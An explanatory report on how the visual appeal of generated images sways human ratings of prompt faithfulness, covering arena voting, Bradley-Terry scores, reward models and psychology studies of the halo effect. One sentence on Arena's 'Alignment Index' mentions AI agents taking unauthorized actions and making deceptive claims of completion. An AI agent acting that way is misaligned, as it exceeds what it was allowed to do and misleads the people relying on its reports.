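# How Visual Impressiveness Distorts Human Judgments of Instruction Following in Generative Models

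## How are generated outputs judged?

A generative model produces an image, a text, a video or a web page from a written instruction, the prompt. Automatic tests capture only part of what people want from such outputs, so developers also ask people, known as raters, to judge them. Developers use these judgments to decide which models are good and to train new ones. But an output can look impressive without doing what the prompt asked, and a single judgment may mix impressiveness with instruction following.

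*Imagen 3* (2024), Google's technical report on its image generator of the same name, gives the example prompt "1 cookie and five bottles". Suppose one model returns a still life in warm evening light, with the cookie in sharp focus but only four bottles. Another returns what looks like a bad phone snapshot of a grey table in flat light, with one cookie and five bottles. Which image should be rated higher?

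Judgments depend on the question raters are asked. Google's team asked several, each in a separate evaluation so that raters would not conflate them. For visual appeal, raters saw two images without the prompt and answered "Which image is more appealing to you?" The still life presumably wins here, and fairly, since raters can't know that the bottle count is wrong. For faithfulness, raters also saw the prompt and picked the image that "better captures the intent of the prompt". They were told to try to ignore defects, as well as style unless the prompt mentioned it, so the snapshot should win. For counting, raters looked at one image at a time and reported how many objects of a given kind it contained. The team then compared their answer with the number in the prompt, a test that only the snapshot passes.

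For the remaining, open question, raters had to imagine using a tool that makes images from prompts and choose the image they "would prefer to see". This wording deliberately lets raters decide what matters most, so two raters can choose different images without either being wrong. Someone making a counting exercise for children would choose the snapshot, while someone who wants a kitchen poster would choose the still life and might not mind the missing bottle.

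### What raters judge

This report distinguishes four judgments of generated outputs. Faithfulness is how closely an output follows the prompt. Visual appeal is how attractive the output looks, regardless of the prompt. Fidelity is freedom from technical defects such as blur, malformed hands and artifacts (stray marks and distortions left by the generator). Overall preference is the answer to an open question such as "which do you prefer?", where the rater decides how much each quality matters. Usage of these terms varies somewhat. For example, *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) defines fidelity as how much a generated image looks like a real photo, which works for photographs but less well for watercolours.

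Image researchers usually call faithfulness to the prompt "alignment", short for text-image alignment, or "prompt adherence". In work on training, "alignment" often means fitting a generator to human preferences of every kind, including preferences about looks. The leaderboard company Arena uses the word in a third sense, unrelated to whether an image matches its prompt. Its "Alignment Index", introduced in October 2026, tracks failures of AI agents such as unauthorized actions and deceptive claims of completion, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

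Faithfulness and appeal are not always easy to separate. Some people add words like "breathtaking" or "award-winning" to their prompts, which makes beauty part of the request. Most prompts also leave many details open. "1 cookie and five bottles" specifies only the objects and how many of each, so an image that shows them in good light on a pleasant table still follows the prompt.

A prompt also may not fully describe what its writer wants. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), who built *Pick-a-Pic*, a public collection of votes on generated images, point out that people often start from an incomplete idea and write a prompt that lacks details. The writer can still recognize the wanted image, but a hired rater, who has only the prompt, may reasonably choose a different one.

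So a vote for the four-bottle still life is hard to interpret by itself, because raters can cast the same vote in three different situations. The rater may have noticed the missing bottle and liked the picture better anyway, which is a legitimate preference, or may never have counted the bottles. Or the picture's beauty may have made it seem the better match to the prompt. This would be an instance of the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises ratings of other, separate qualities.

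### Rating scales and pairwise comparisons

Raters usually judge outputs in one of two ways. On a rating scale, they score one output at a time, for instance from 1 to 5 for faithfulness. In a pairwise comparison, they see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, often with the option of a tie.

Comparing is the easier task, and Otani and colleagues note that it tends to produce more consistent answers. Its weakness is that the result is only relative. An image can win because it is good or because its rival is poor, and since generators improve quickly, last year's rivals soon stop being useful yardsticks. Marks on a scale can stand on their own and be compared across years, at least in principle, which is why Otani and colleagues prefer them. The price is a harder task and noisier answers, and much then hangs on the exact wording of the question and of the labels. (A common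 slip is to label only the ends of the scale, "worst" and "best", and leave raters to guess what a 3 means.)

For most of the Imagen 3 evaluation, Google's team asked raters to compare outputs in pairs instead of scoring each one. One rater's 4 may be another rater's 3, and the team found such scores difficult to calibrate across a large pool of people. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the first big arena, which used pairwise comparisons for the same reason. Its builders couldn't realistically enforce a common grading standard on a crowd of anonymous visitors, but anyone can say which of two answers is better.

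A pairwise vote on overall preference records less than separate ratings do. On separate scales, the still life might receive 5 for appeal and 3 for faithfulness, and the snapshot 2 and 5, so an analyst could see how much the images differ on each criterion. The vote records only which image won, not by how much or why. This information is lost mostly because the question is open, and only partly because the images are compared in pairs. The format and the question are separate choices, since Google's team used pairwise comparisons for faithfulness alone. They are easy to confuse because the best-known pairwise platforms ask an open question.

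### How an arena works

An arena is a public website that ranks models using votes from visitors, who compare outputs without knowing which models made them. The research organization LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena for language models in spring 2023. The project has since become a company, Arena, which also has leaderboards for images, image editing, video, web pages and other outputs. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

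*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a comparison, or "battle", works in the text version. A visitor types a prompt, and the platform draws two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both, and then votes for one of them, declares a tie, or rejects both by pressing "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from people who already know the names do not count toward the ranking. These rules keep a model's reputation out of the judgment, but the answer's appearance can still influence the vote.

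Arena's visitors write the prompts, so the votes cover what people want from these systems, and voters usually know what they wanted from the prompt. They also choose the criterion, because *How It Works* tells them to decide which answer "best fits your needs", a question about overall preference. Nobody checks afterwards whether the winning answer met the prompt's requirements.

Arena adds a model to its leaderboard only after the model has received at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, according to the policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. For images, Arena also uses a language model to filter out prompts that aren't sensible image requests, such as one for a written résumé. This filter removed about 15% of prompts.

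The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs its arena differently. Under its current *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the company supplies the prompts and screens the evaluators, who must spend a minimum time with each output before voting. Short hints direct their attention to the aspects being tested, and they then select the output they prefer. When the company launched its image arena in 2024, it told evaluators to select the image that "best reflects the prompt". Those two instructions could easily produce different winners for the cookie and the bottles, but a reader of either leaderboard would see much the same list of models with "Elo" scores.

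### From votes to scores

Most arenas compute that score with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength per competitor. Write $\xi_m$ for the strength of model $m$. The probability that $m$ beats another model $m'$ is then

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'})}}$$

Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 in strength gives about 73%. Only the difference between two strengths matters, so an analyst can set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it.

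A computer estimates the models' strengths by searching for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, write this as a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each battle becomes a row of numbers with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model, and the outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. In 2023, LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. The method can compare two models that never met, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them.

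Leaderboards rarely print $\xi$ itself. They stretch it to the range of Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. With ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

For a 100-point lead the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so A should win about 64% of comparisons. (With ties as half-wins, the figure is strictly an average score rather than a share of outright wins.) Other leads work out like this:

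| Lead in points | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of wins | 51% | 57% | 64% | 76% | 91% |

Arena calls the stretching "purely cosmetic", and it changes no prediction. The name "Elo" is also a leftover, from when Chatbot Arena used the chess procedure, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. In the blog post *Chatbot Arena*, LMSYS (2023) explained that the platform switched to Bradley-Terry because it has every past vote on file and because most models, unlike chess players, stay the same over time.

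A small lead on a leaderboard is weak evidence that people prefer one model to another. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, released in September 2026, ranked first with 1195 points, and its sibling Flare ranked second with 1189. A six-point lead corresponds to winning about 51 of 100 comparisons, and each score has a margin of error of nine points, so the scores don't establish which of the two should rank first. Sunburst should win about three in four comparisons against the older model FLUX.2 [dev], whose score the leaderboard fixes at 1000 points.

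"Strength" in this model means strength at winning votes, for whatever reason people cast them. If voters choose the glowing still life, the $\xi$ of its generator rises just as it would have if they had rewarded a correct count. (Arena's style control, which adds measured differences in length and formatting to the regression, is an attempt to take out part of this.)

### From votes to the next model

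Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a number predicting how people would score that output. One example is PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues built from the Pick-a-Pic votes. Visitors to their website wrote a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie, and the site then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The team started from CLIP, a model that places texts and images in a common space so that an image lands near a fitting description. They then adjusted it until its scores $s$ matched the votes as closely as possible, taking the probability that a person prefers image $y_1$ to image $y_2$ for prompt $x$ to be $e^{s(x,y_1)} / (e^{s(x,y_1)} + e^{s(x,y_2)})$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, except that each strength now belongs to one image for one prompt instead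 of to a whole generator. The trained model can therefore score images that nobody has voted on. Its scores predict people's votes, whatever mixture of appeal, fidelity and faithfulness those votes reflect.

Preference-based training adjusts the generator so that its outputs score higher with raters or with a reward model. One method has the generator produce many outputs, scores them with the reward model, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Another, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs that people have voted on, making the generator more likely to produce the preferred output relative to the rejected one. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, describes how researchers applied DPO to Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, using more than 851,000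 pairs from Pick-a-Pic. Those votes concern images from 2023 generators, but *FestDPO* (2026), a recent paper on preference-based training, still uses the dataset.

The same vote can affect both how generators are ranked and how they are trained. Kirstain and colleagues used Pick-a-Pic votes to compare generators and to train PickScore, and Arena shares some of its visitors' feedback with model developers, including those testing unreleased models. A vote for the four-bottle still life moves its generator up slightly in the ranking. If the vote is also used as training data, a reward model learns to score the still life above the snapshot for "1 cookie and five bottles", and training against that reward model pushes the next generator a little toward similar images.

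## Why might a striking output seem more faithful than it is?

A rater might choose the four-bottle still life because of the halo effect, because they missed the fault, or because they simply prefer beautiful images. The rater makes a mistake in the first two cases, but in the third the mistake comes later, when someone treats the vote as a measure of instruction following.

Under a halo effect, a rater may know there are four bottles and still feel that the glowing picture captures the prompt better than the grey snapshot.

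Raters may miss a fault because counting takes effort. To a rater who doesn't count, two images that both contain a cookie and some bottles seem equally faithful, so the rater picks the better-looking one. A polished picture might also make the rater less likely to suspect a fault, but people can overlook a missing bottle in an ugly picture too.

### The halo effect in psychology

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, in a study of how people rate others. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports some of the figures. One judge rated 137 aviation cadets on an army scale, and the ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). When eight judges rated the same men, the ratings for general ability as an officer correlated on average at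 0.67 with those for flying ability, a much more specialized skill.

These suspiciously high correlations can't prove a halo effect. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *The Halo Effect* that people with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average, in which case accurate ratings would correlate too. Likewise, a newer image generator may be better at both lighting a scene and drawing the requested number of bottles, so high marks for both could be correct. Raters can even err in the other direction. In *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990) note several studies in which qualities were more closely related in reality than in the ratings.

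To demonstrate a halo effect, researchers have to change one quality and hold the other fixed. *What is beautiful is good* (Dion, Berscheid and Walster, 1972) asked people to judge strangers from photographs. Earlier raters had sorted the strangers into good-looking, average and homely, according to *Physical Attractiveness*, lecture notes from the University of Southampton. Participants credited the good-looking strangers with more desirable personalities and expected them to do better in most areas of life. Nisbett and Wilson considered this weak evidence because the participants had almost nothing else to go on. People who guess a stranger's kindness from a photograph aren't ignoring better information, whereas a rater with a prompt and an image can check one against the other.

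An experiment by Landy and Sigall from 1974, which Nisbett and Wilson summarize, comes closer to that situation. Male students marked an essay, believing that its author was either an attractive or an unattractive woman. They gave substantially higher marks when they thought she was attractive, especially if the essay was poor. These students had the whole essay in front of them. (The beauty belonged to the supposed author, though, and not to the essay.)

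Nisbett and Wilson filmed two interviews with the same Belgian psychology instructor. He was warm and respectful towards students in one, but cold in the other, where he explained that he set weekly quizzes because otherwise "you can't trust them to do the reading." Each of 118 students watched one version. Most who saw the warm instructor found his physical appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold one found it irritating. Students who saw the cold version also rated his mannerisms and accent as less appealing. In case he had smiled more when he was being warm, the researchers showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the versions.

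The students seemed unaware of this effect. When the researchers asked some of them whether liking or disliking the instructor had affected their other ratings, most said no. The researchers asked others whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said these traits had made them like him less, but the influence had run roughly the other way. Asking raters whether an image's beauty swayed them is therefore a weak test of whether it did.

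The experiment differs from the cookie and bottle cases in two ways. It shows that general liking can affect judgments of particular qualities, whereas in these cases an output's looks would have to affect judgments of its faithfulness, perhaps by making people like it more overall. Also, the appeal of an accent is a matter of taste, while the number of bottles has a right answer.

In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) ran photographs of 462 people through a beauty filter and had 2,748 participants rate ten faces each on seven-point scales. No participant saw the same person both with and without the filter. The filter raised people's mean attractiveness rating from 3.57 to 5.01 and also raised their ratings for intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness.

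Among the original photographs, one extra point of attractiveness went with 0.30 extra points of rated intelligence, compared with 0.12 among the filtered ones. For trustworthiness the figure fell from 0.20 to 0.17, and for sociability and happiness it stayed between 0.35 and 0.39. Gulati and colleagues suspect saturation, meaning that extra beauty adds little beyond some level, at least to ratings of intelligence and trustworthiness. If the same holds for generated images, looks should distort a comparison between two polished outputs less than one between a polished output and a plain one.

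Not every study finds a halo effect. Timmerman and Hewitt compared photographs of two *Cosmopolitan* models before and after professional make-up, and the make-up raised ratings of attractiveness but not of other traits. Gulati and colleagues think saturation may explain this, since the women were probably very attractive to begin with. The evidence on morality is mixed. PsyPost's *The beautiful is moral stereotype may be an illusion* mentions some studies that found no effect and others in which people judged attractive individuals more harshly, as vain or manipulative. Tissera and colleagues (2022) only partly replicated the findings of *What Is Beautiful Is Good and More Accurately Understood* (Lorenzo, Biesanz and Human, 2010). They found stronger support for the claim that attractive people are viewed more positively than for the claim that they are viewed more accurately.

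The question raters are asked also matters. Hill (1974) describes an experiment by Mathis in which people relied on the beauty stereotype when rating traits but not when predicting specific behaviours. If that carries over to images, a halo should affect answers to "How well does this match the prompt?" more than answers to "How many bottles are there?"

### Ease of processing

Beauty and apparent correctness might also go together because both depend on processing fluency, the ease with which someone takes in a picture or a statement. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, propose that people enjoy looking at things more when they can process them easily, and use this to explain the appeal of symmetry, repetition, typical examples and strong contrast between a figure and its background. Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013), in *A general model of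 fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, describe an experiment in which an outline appeared for 25 milliseconds before each picture. Participants judged pictures prettier after a matching outline, which should have made the pictures easier to take in, than after the outline of a different picture.

People are also more likely to accept a statement as true when it is easy to process, so Schwarz (2023) argues that something incidental can make the same thing seem both beautiful and true. A rater judging faithfulness is in effect deciding whether the statement "this image shows one cookie and five bottles" is true, and a clean, well-lit picture might make it feel true. The sense of ease would then cause both the impression of beauty and the higher rating, rather than beauty causing the rating.

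It is uncertain how far this applies to images. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth Is in the Mind, but Beauty Is in the Eye*, report that fluency effects depend on whether the source of the ease matches the quality people are judging. Visual clarity could therefore make an image prettier without making it seem more faithful. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, cite separate research linking liking to features that are hard to process, so the appeal of some striking images may have little to do with ease. A clear picture also makes its bottles easier to count, which should help raters notice that one is missing.

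### The cost of checking

A simpler explanation for missed faults is that checking takes work. *Imagen 3* piloted its usual faithfulness question on prompts averaging 136 words. Raters had to read the whole prompt and check the details in two images, which the team found "too challenging and cumbersome," so it abandoned the approach.

In the replacement, the prompts were detailed captions of real photographs from a collection called DOCCI, and raters compared the content of the generated images with the photograph each prompt described. The team told them to concentrate on the objects, their positions and their orientation, and to ignore style, photographic technique and image quality.

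Comparing an image with a reference photograph is presumably easier than checking it against a hundred words of text, but it measures something slightly different, because no caption records everything in a photograph. An image could match every word of the caption, and a rater might still mark it down because a chair the caption never mentions is on the wrong side of the room. Most people who write prompts also have no reference photograph to compare against.

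The pilots show that long prompts are hard to check. They don't show how often raters miss faults, or whether raters would be less swayed by good looks if they put in more effort. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), slower participants tended to favour attractive faces less, which hints that effort might help, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

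### A worked example

A small model shows how a halo and missed faults can combine. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a prompt contains four requirements. Image A meets three of them, which earns it 7.5 out of 10 for faithfulness, and it scores 8 for appeal. Image B meets all four, which earns it 10, but scores only 5 for appeal. Let $h$ be the strength of the halo effect, so that

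$$\text{rated faithfulness} = \text{perceived faithfulness} + h \times \text{appeal}$$

If raters see the fault in A, then A overtakes B only when

$$7.5 + 8h > 10 + 5h, \quad \text{that is, when } h > \frac{2.5}{3} \approx 0.83$$

(The totals can exceed 10, so they are best read as the strength of an impression before the rater turns it into a mark.)

A halo of 0.83 is very strong. In the study of beauty filters, each additional point of attractiveness was associated with 0.12 to 0.39 more points on other traits, even though raters had only a face to judge. Faces and prompts differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a halo alone would rarely make up for a whole requirement that the rater noticed was missing.

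Suppose raters notice the fault only 60% of the time, and otherwise take A for a perfect 10. A's average perceived faithfulness rises to 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.5. It trails B by 1.5 points instead of 2.5, and the threshold for $h$ falls to 1.5/3, or 0.5. With a smaller halo of 0.3, A scores higher than B on average if raters notice the fault less than 36% of the time.

Pairwise votes follow a different pattern from average ratings. The 40% of raters who miss the fault see two equally faithful images, so even a tiny halo makes all of them choose A. The other 60% still choose B unless $h$ exceeds 0.83. Below that threshold A loses, but it gets 40% of the votes when it should get none. If fewer than half of the raters notice the fault, even a tiny halo gives A the majority.

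A legitimate taste for beauty has the same effect in this arithmetic as the halo. Suppose raters are asked for their overall preference, and those who see the fault add $w$ points for each point of appeal because they value it. Then A wins when $w + h$ exceeds 0.83. A rater with $w = 0.9$ and no halo votes exactly like one with $h = 0.9$ and no interest in beauty, although only the second has misjudged anything. An analyst therefore can't separate $w$ from $h$ using such votes, however many they collect.

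### Telling the explanations apart

Asking raters which output follows the prompt better, as well as which they prefer, can separate taste from the two errors. Raters who prefer A but say that B follows the prompt better are knowingly choosing the less faithful output. Raters who prefer A and also say that it follows the prompt better must have missed a fault or been influenced by a halo effect.

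To find out which, a researcher could split the raters into two groups and have one group count the bottles before rating faithfulness. Raters who count only after judging the image may discover the fault too late for it to affect their judgment. If A's advantage disappears in the group that counts first, missed faults were responsible. Any advantage that remains among raters who have just counted four bottles looks like a halo effect.

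| Test | If raters value beauty | If there is a halo | If raters miss the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about faithfulness | B wins | A can win | A can win |
| Have raters count the bottles first | They may still prefer A overall | They still rate A's faithfulness too highly | They rate B as more faithful |
| Show the same correct content in two styles | Equal faithfulness ratings | The prettier version gets a higher faithfulness rating | Equal faithfulness ratings |

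The test with two styles follows the design of the beauty-filter and Belgian-instructor studies. A researcher could show one cookie and five bottles in warm light to some raters and in flat light to others. Both images match the prompt, which does not mention light, so a higher faithfulness rating for the warm version would have to come from its looks, whether through a halo or through ease of processing. Separate raters should count the objects in both versions to confirm that they match, much as silent videos were used to confirm that the instructor's appearance had stayed the same. Repeating the test with only four bottles in each image would show whether people overlook the missing bottle more often when the picture is beautiful.

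## When people choose the output they prefer, how much do looks count?

Looks count for a lot when people choose between generated images, but how much depends on the raters' task and on how different the images were. It also depends on the researchers, because some of those who collected the best-known image votes told raters how to weigh beauty against faithfulness to the prompt.

### The raters' instructions

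In Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues asked voters to select their "preferred option" among images made from the voters' own prompts, and let them decide how much looks should count relative to following the prompt.

For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 people to build Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPD v2), which contains 798,090 comparisons. The guidelines asked them to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", considering both image quality and the match with the prompt. If one image had better aesthetic appeal and fidelity, they had to rank it first even if the other matched the prompt better. They were to use the match mainly to decide between images that looked about equally good.

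One of the worked examples uses the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head". The first image shows a cat with elf ears where the horns should be. The second is blurry and badly malformed, with parts of the animal repeated. The guidelines rank the first image higher, which most people would probably accept. But the same rule ranks the four-bottle still life above the correct snapshot, whatever the annotator thinks about the missing bottle. An annotator who voted for the still life in HPD v2 may therefore have been following the rule, rather than making a mistake or expressing a personal taste for beauty.

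Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts they took from users to remove many of the style words, such as "hyper-realistic" or the names of artists, because these words often contradict each other and confuse annotators. As a result, fewer prompts in HPD v2 ask for beauty, so a preference for the prettier image is harder to explain as a preference for the image that better follows the prompt.

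*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave its annotators a milder version of the same priority. The paper's dataset and the reward model trained on it are also called ImageReward. Annotators scored each image from 1 to 7 for faithfulness to the prompt, fidelity and overall quality before ranking the four to nine images made for that prompt. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the scores. Scoring the images this way at least made annotators consider the prompt for every image.

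When the criteria conflicted, though, fidelity and harmlessness outranked faithfulness "for most tasks". Beauty was part of fidelity, whose top score was for "beautiful and coordinated pictures" without errors. The exception was an image that clearly matched the prompt better and was only slightly worse in other ways. The snapshot could win under this exception if the annotator considered a missing bottle a clear mismatch and flat light a slight flaw.

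Even under the same instructions, raters may weigh looks differently. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses Pick-a-Pic to fit a separate reward model to each of 631 very active users, on the grounds that people's visual preferences differ. If they do, any single figure for the weight of looks is an average over people who may differ quite a bit.

### Predicting votes without the prompt

If looks decide most votes, it should be possible to predict the votes without knowing the prompt. Several research teams have tested this, mostly as a side result of comparing scoring models. They used an aesthetics predictor, which is trained on people's ratings of images and scores an image's attractiveness from the image alone. CLIP is a natural comparison because it scores how well an image fits the prompt. For each pair of images, the researchers checked whether people had chosen the one with the higher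 score.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the two on HPD v2, ImageReward and their own collection, MHP. Kirstain and colleagues ran the comparison on Pick-a-Pic. The last column below shows how often one person's choice matched another's. Those figures come from Wu and colleagues for the first two rows and from Kirstain and colleagues for Pick-a-Pic.

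| Votes | Aesthetics predictor (image only) | CLIP (image and prompt) | A second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v2 | 72.6% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| ImageReward | 57.4% | 54.3% | 65.3% |
| MHP, overall preference | 62.9% | 63.7% | – |
| Pick-a-Pic | 56.8% | 60.8% | 68.0% |

On HPD v2, the aesthetics predictor does slightly better than CLIP, although it never receives the prompt. Wu and colleagues ran the same comparison and found a much larger gap, 76.8% for the aesthetics predictor against 65.1% for CLIP. It is unclear why the two papers differ. In Wu and colleagues' results, the aesthetics predictor matched a person's choice almost as often as a second person did.

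On Pick-a-Pic it was useless. Random guessing also scores 56.8% there, because Kirstain and colleagues gave partial credit for ties.

This pattern fits the instructions, since looks predict votes best where the guidelines put looks first and worst where people judged images for their own prompts. But the collections also contain different images. The HPD v2 test set mixes nine generators of very uneven quality. Annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0. A predictor can get the easy pairs right by recognizing the output of a poor generator, which is probably also worse at following prompts. Pick-a-Pic compares a few generators of more similar quality, and sometimes one generator with itself at different settings. So the predictor might have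 done better on HPD v2 even if both groups had received the same instructions.

A correct prediction also doesn't show that the rater ignored the prompt, because attractive images may be more faithful as well. MHP gives some idea of the overlap, since its annotators judged every pair separately for aesthetics, faithfulness, detail quality and overall preference. The aesthetics predictor matched 69% of the faithfulness judgments, again without receiving the prompt. Either the prettier images followed their prompts better, or their looks influenced the faithfulness judgments. CLIP matched 68% of the aesthetics judgments, so it isn't a pure measure of faithfulness either.

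CLIP is also not always a good measure of faithfulness. *Imagen 3* tested automatic measures against human raters in 30 comparisons between generators, where either one generator was judged more faithful or the two generators tied. CLIP matched the raters' verdict in only 13 of the 30, while VQAScore, a newer measure, matched it in 24. A narrow win over CLIP is therefore weak evidence that beauty matters more than faithfulness.

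MHP probably offers the fairest comparison of the two predictors, because each was about equally accurate on the judgments it was meant to predict. The aesthetics predictor matched 82.9% of the aesthetics judgments, and CLIP matched 82.7% of the faithfulness judgments. They also matched similar shares of the overall preference votes, at 62.9% and 63.7%, which suggests that looks and faithfulness influenced those votes about equally.

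Both predictors did much worse on overall preference, which is odd because it should be largely a mixture of the qualities they predict well. They did about equally badly on detail quality, at 60% and 62%. Detail quality covers textures, blur and distorted faces or hands, so it is close to what this report calls fidelity. Perhaps malformed hands and similar defects weighed heavily in the overall judgments, and neither predictor was good at detecting them.

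Kirstain and colleagues also used the predictors to select the best image from many candidates for each prompt, some of them generated from slightly altered versions of the prompt. People preferred PickScore's choice to the generator's ordinary output 71% of the time, and to the aesthetics predictor's choice 85% of the time. Selecting for looks alone thus seems to have produced images that people liked less than unselected ones, though this comparison is indirect. The prettier image in a typical pair from one of these datasets may also be reasonably faithful to the prompt, but the prettiest of many candidates can stray further from it.

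### Comparing several ratings of one pair

Having people rate several qualities of the same pair of images may show more directly what their preferences depend on. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) collected such ratings from more than 40 AI researchers, who each judged about 30 pairs of images from 14 open generators. Each pair had one rater, who compared the two images on a five-step scale for overall preference, aesthetics, style, artifacts, anatomy, composition and object adherence (whether the image contained the "relevant objects from the prompt").

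Overall preference correlated strongly with aesthetics and every other quality except object adherence. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that object adherence may matter relatively little to people's preferences.

The composition ratings suggest that people care whether an image follows the prompt. Raters were told that composition meant the "location/count" details of the prompt, which are also part of faithfulness, and these ratings correlated strongly with overall preference. The still life and the snapshot both contain a cookie and bottles, so they would tie on object adherence, but the missing bottle would count against the still life on composition.

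The low correlation for object adherence might also mean that the two images rarely differed in their objects. One of the prompts was "a tiger standing by some flowers", and most generators can manage a tiger and some flowers. Suppose one image has the better objects in a share $p$ of all pairs, and the two images tie in the rest. Suppose also that raters care so much about objects that they always prefer the image with the better ones, and that in tied pairs their preference is unrelated to objects. Code each rating as +1 if it favours the first image, −1 if it favours the second and 0 for a tie. If each image is equally likely to be favoured, the correlation between object adherence and overall preference is

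$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p} \times \sqrt{1}} = \sqrt{p}$$

If the objects differ in 10% of pairs, the correlation is only 0.32, even though the objects decided the vote every time they differed. If they differ in 40% of pairs, it is 0.63. A correlation therefore depends on both how much people care about a quality and how often the images differ in it. As generators get better at following prompts, looks should decide a growing share of votes even if people care about the prompt as much as ever.

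There is some evidence against this explanation. Parthasarathy and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, rate the same pairs, and its object adherence ratings did correlate highly with its overall ratings. That would be unlikely if the objects almost never differed. But its ratings may reflect differences that people didn't see or thought too small to mention.

The high correlations for looks are also hard to interpret, because one person gave all seven ratings for a pair and a halo effect could account for part of them. Comparing one person's rating of aesthetics with another person's overall preference would remove much of this problem, but that requires several raters per pair. The choice of AI researchers as raters is less worrying, because college students gave similar ratings on a subset of the pairs, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.88.

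### Ranking the same generators on separate questions

Another approach is to rank whole generators separately for appeal, faithfulness and overall preference, and see whether the preference ranking is closer to the ranking for appeal or the one for faithfulness. *Imagen 3* reports one of the larger comparisons of this kind, in which the Google team collected 366,569 ratings of six generators from 3,225 people, including ratings for the harder tests of faithfulness and counting. Midjourney v6 came first for visual appeal, with Imagen 3 second, but Imagen 3 came first for both faithfulness and overall preference. If people had chosen by looks alone, Midjourney should have come first for overall preference too.

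The strength of this evidence varies with the prompts. On the largest of the three prompt sets, 1,600 prompts from professional designers, the two models were almost level on visual appeal, and Imagen 3 was clearly ahead on faithfulness to the prompt. Imagen 3 was also clearly ahead on overall preference, but this doesn't show that raters cared more about faithfulness than about looks, because when two images are about equally attractive, raters who care only a little about faithfulness can still choose the more faithful one.

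The smallest set, with 170 prompts, is more informative. Midjourney had a significant lead on appeal there, while the three most faithful models were about level. Overall, the top four models finished close together with Imagen 3 slightly ahead, so Midjourney's lead in appeal was not enough to put it first.

Raters could have been reacting to something other than faithfulness. The team asked no separate question about fidelity, so Imagen 3 may have gained some votes by producing fewer malformed hands. The wording of the open question may have had the opposite effect. The team told raters to select "I am indifferent" if both images were "equally appealing", which could have nudged some of them towards judging looks.

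In December 2024 the team repeated the three comparisons with a newer version of Imagen 3 and five more competing generators. This time Imagen 3 led on all three questions. A generator that leads on both appeal and faithfulness should win overall however people weigh the two, so this result doesn't show how much each one counts.

Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) also asked separate questions in *BAFIS*, a much smaller study. Visitors to a website compared images of people in various occupations, made from English or German prompts such as "A photo of the face of an accountant". In 459 comparisons, they voted separately on image quality (defined as realism and aesthetics), faithfulness, and bias in the gender and ethnicity of the people shown. The researchers did not ask about overall preference, but they compared their rankings with those of two public arenas, including the one run by Artificial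 Analysis.

| Generator | Quality score | Faithfulness score | Artificial Analysis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 1176 | 1004 | 1108 |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 1042 | 974 | 1105 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 971 | 1028 | 992 |
| Playground v2.5 | 943 | 973 | 1047 |
| DALL·E 3 | 868 | 1021 | 1026 |

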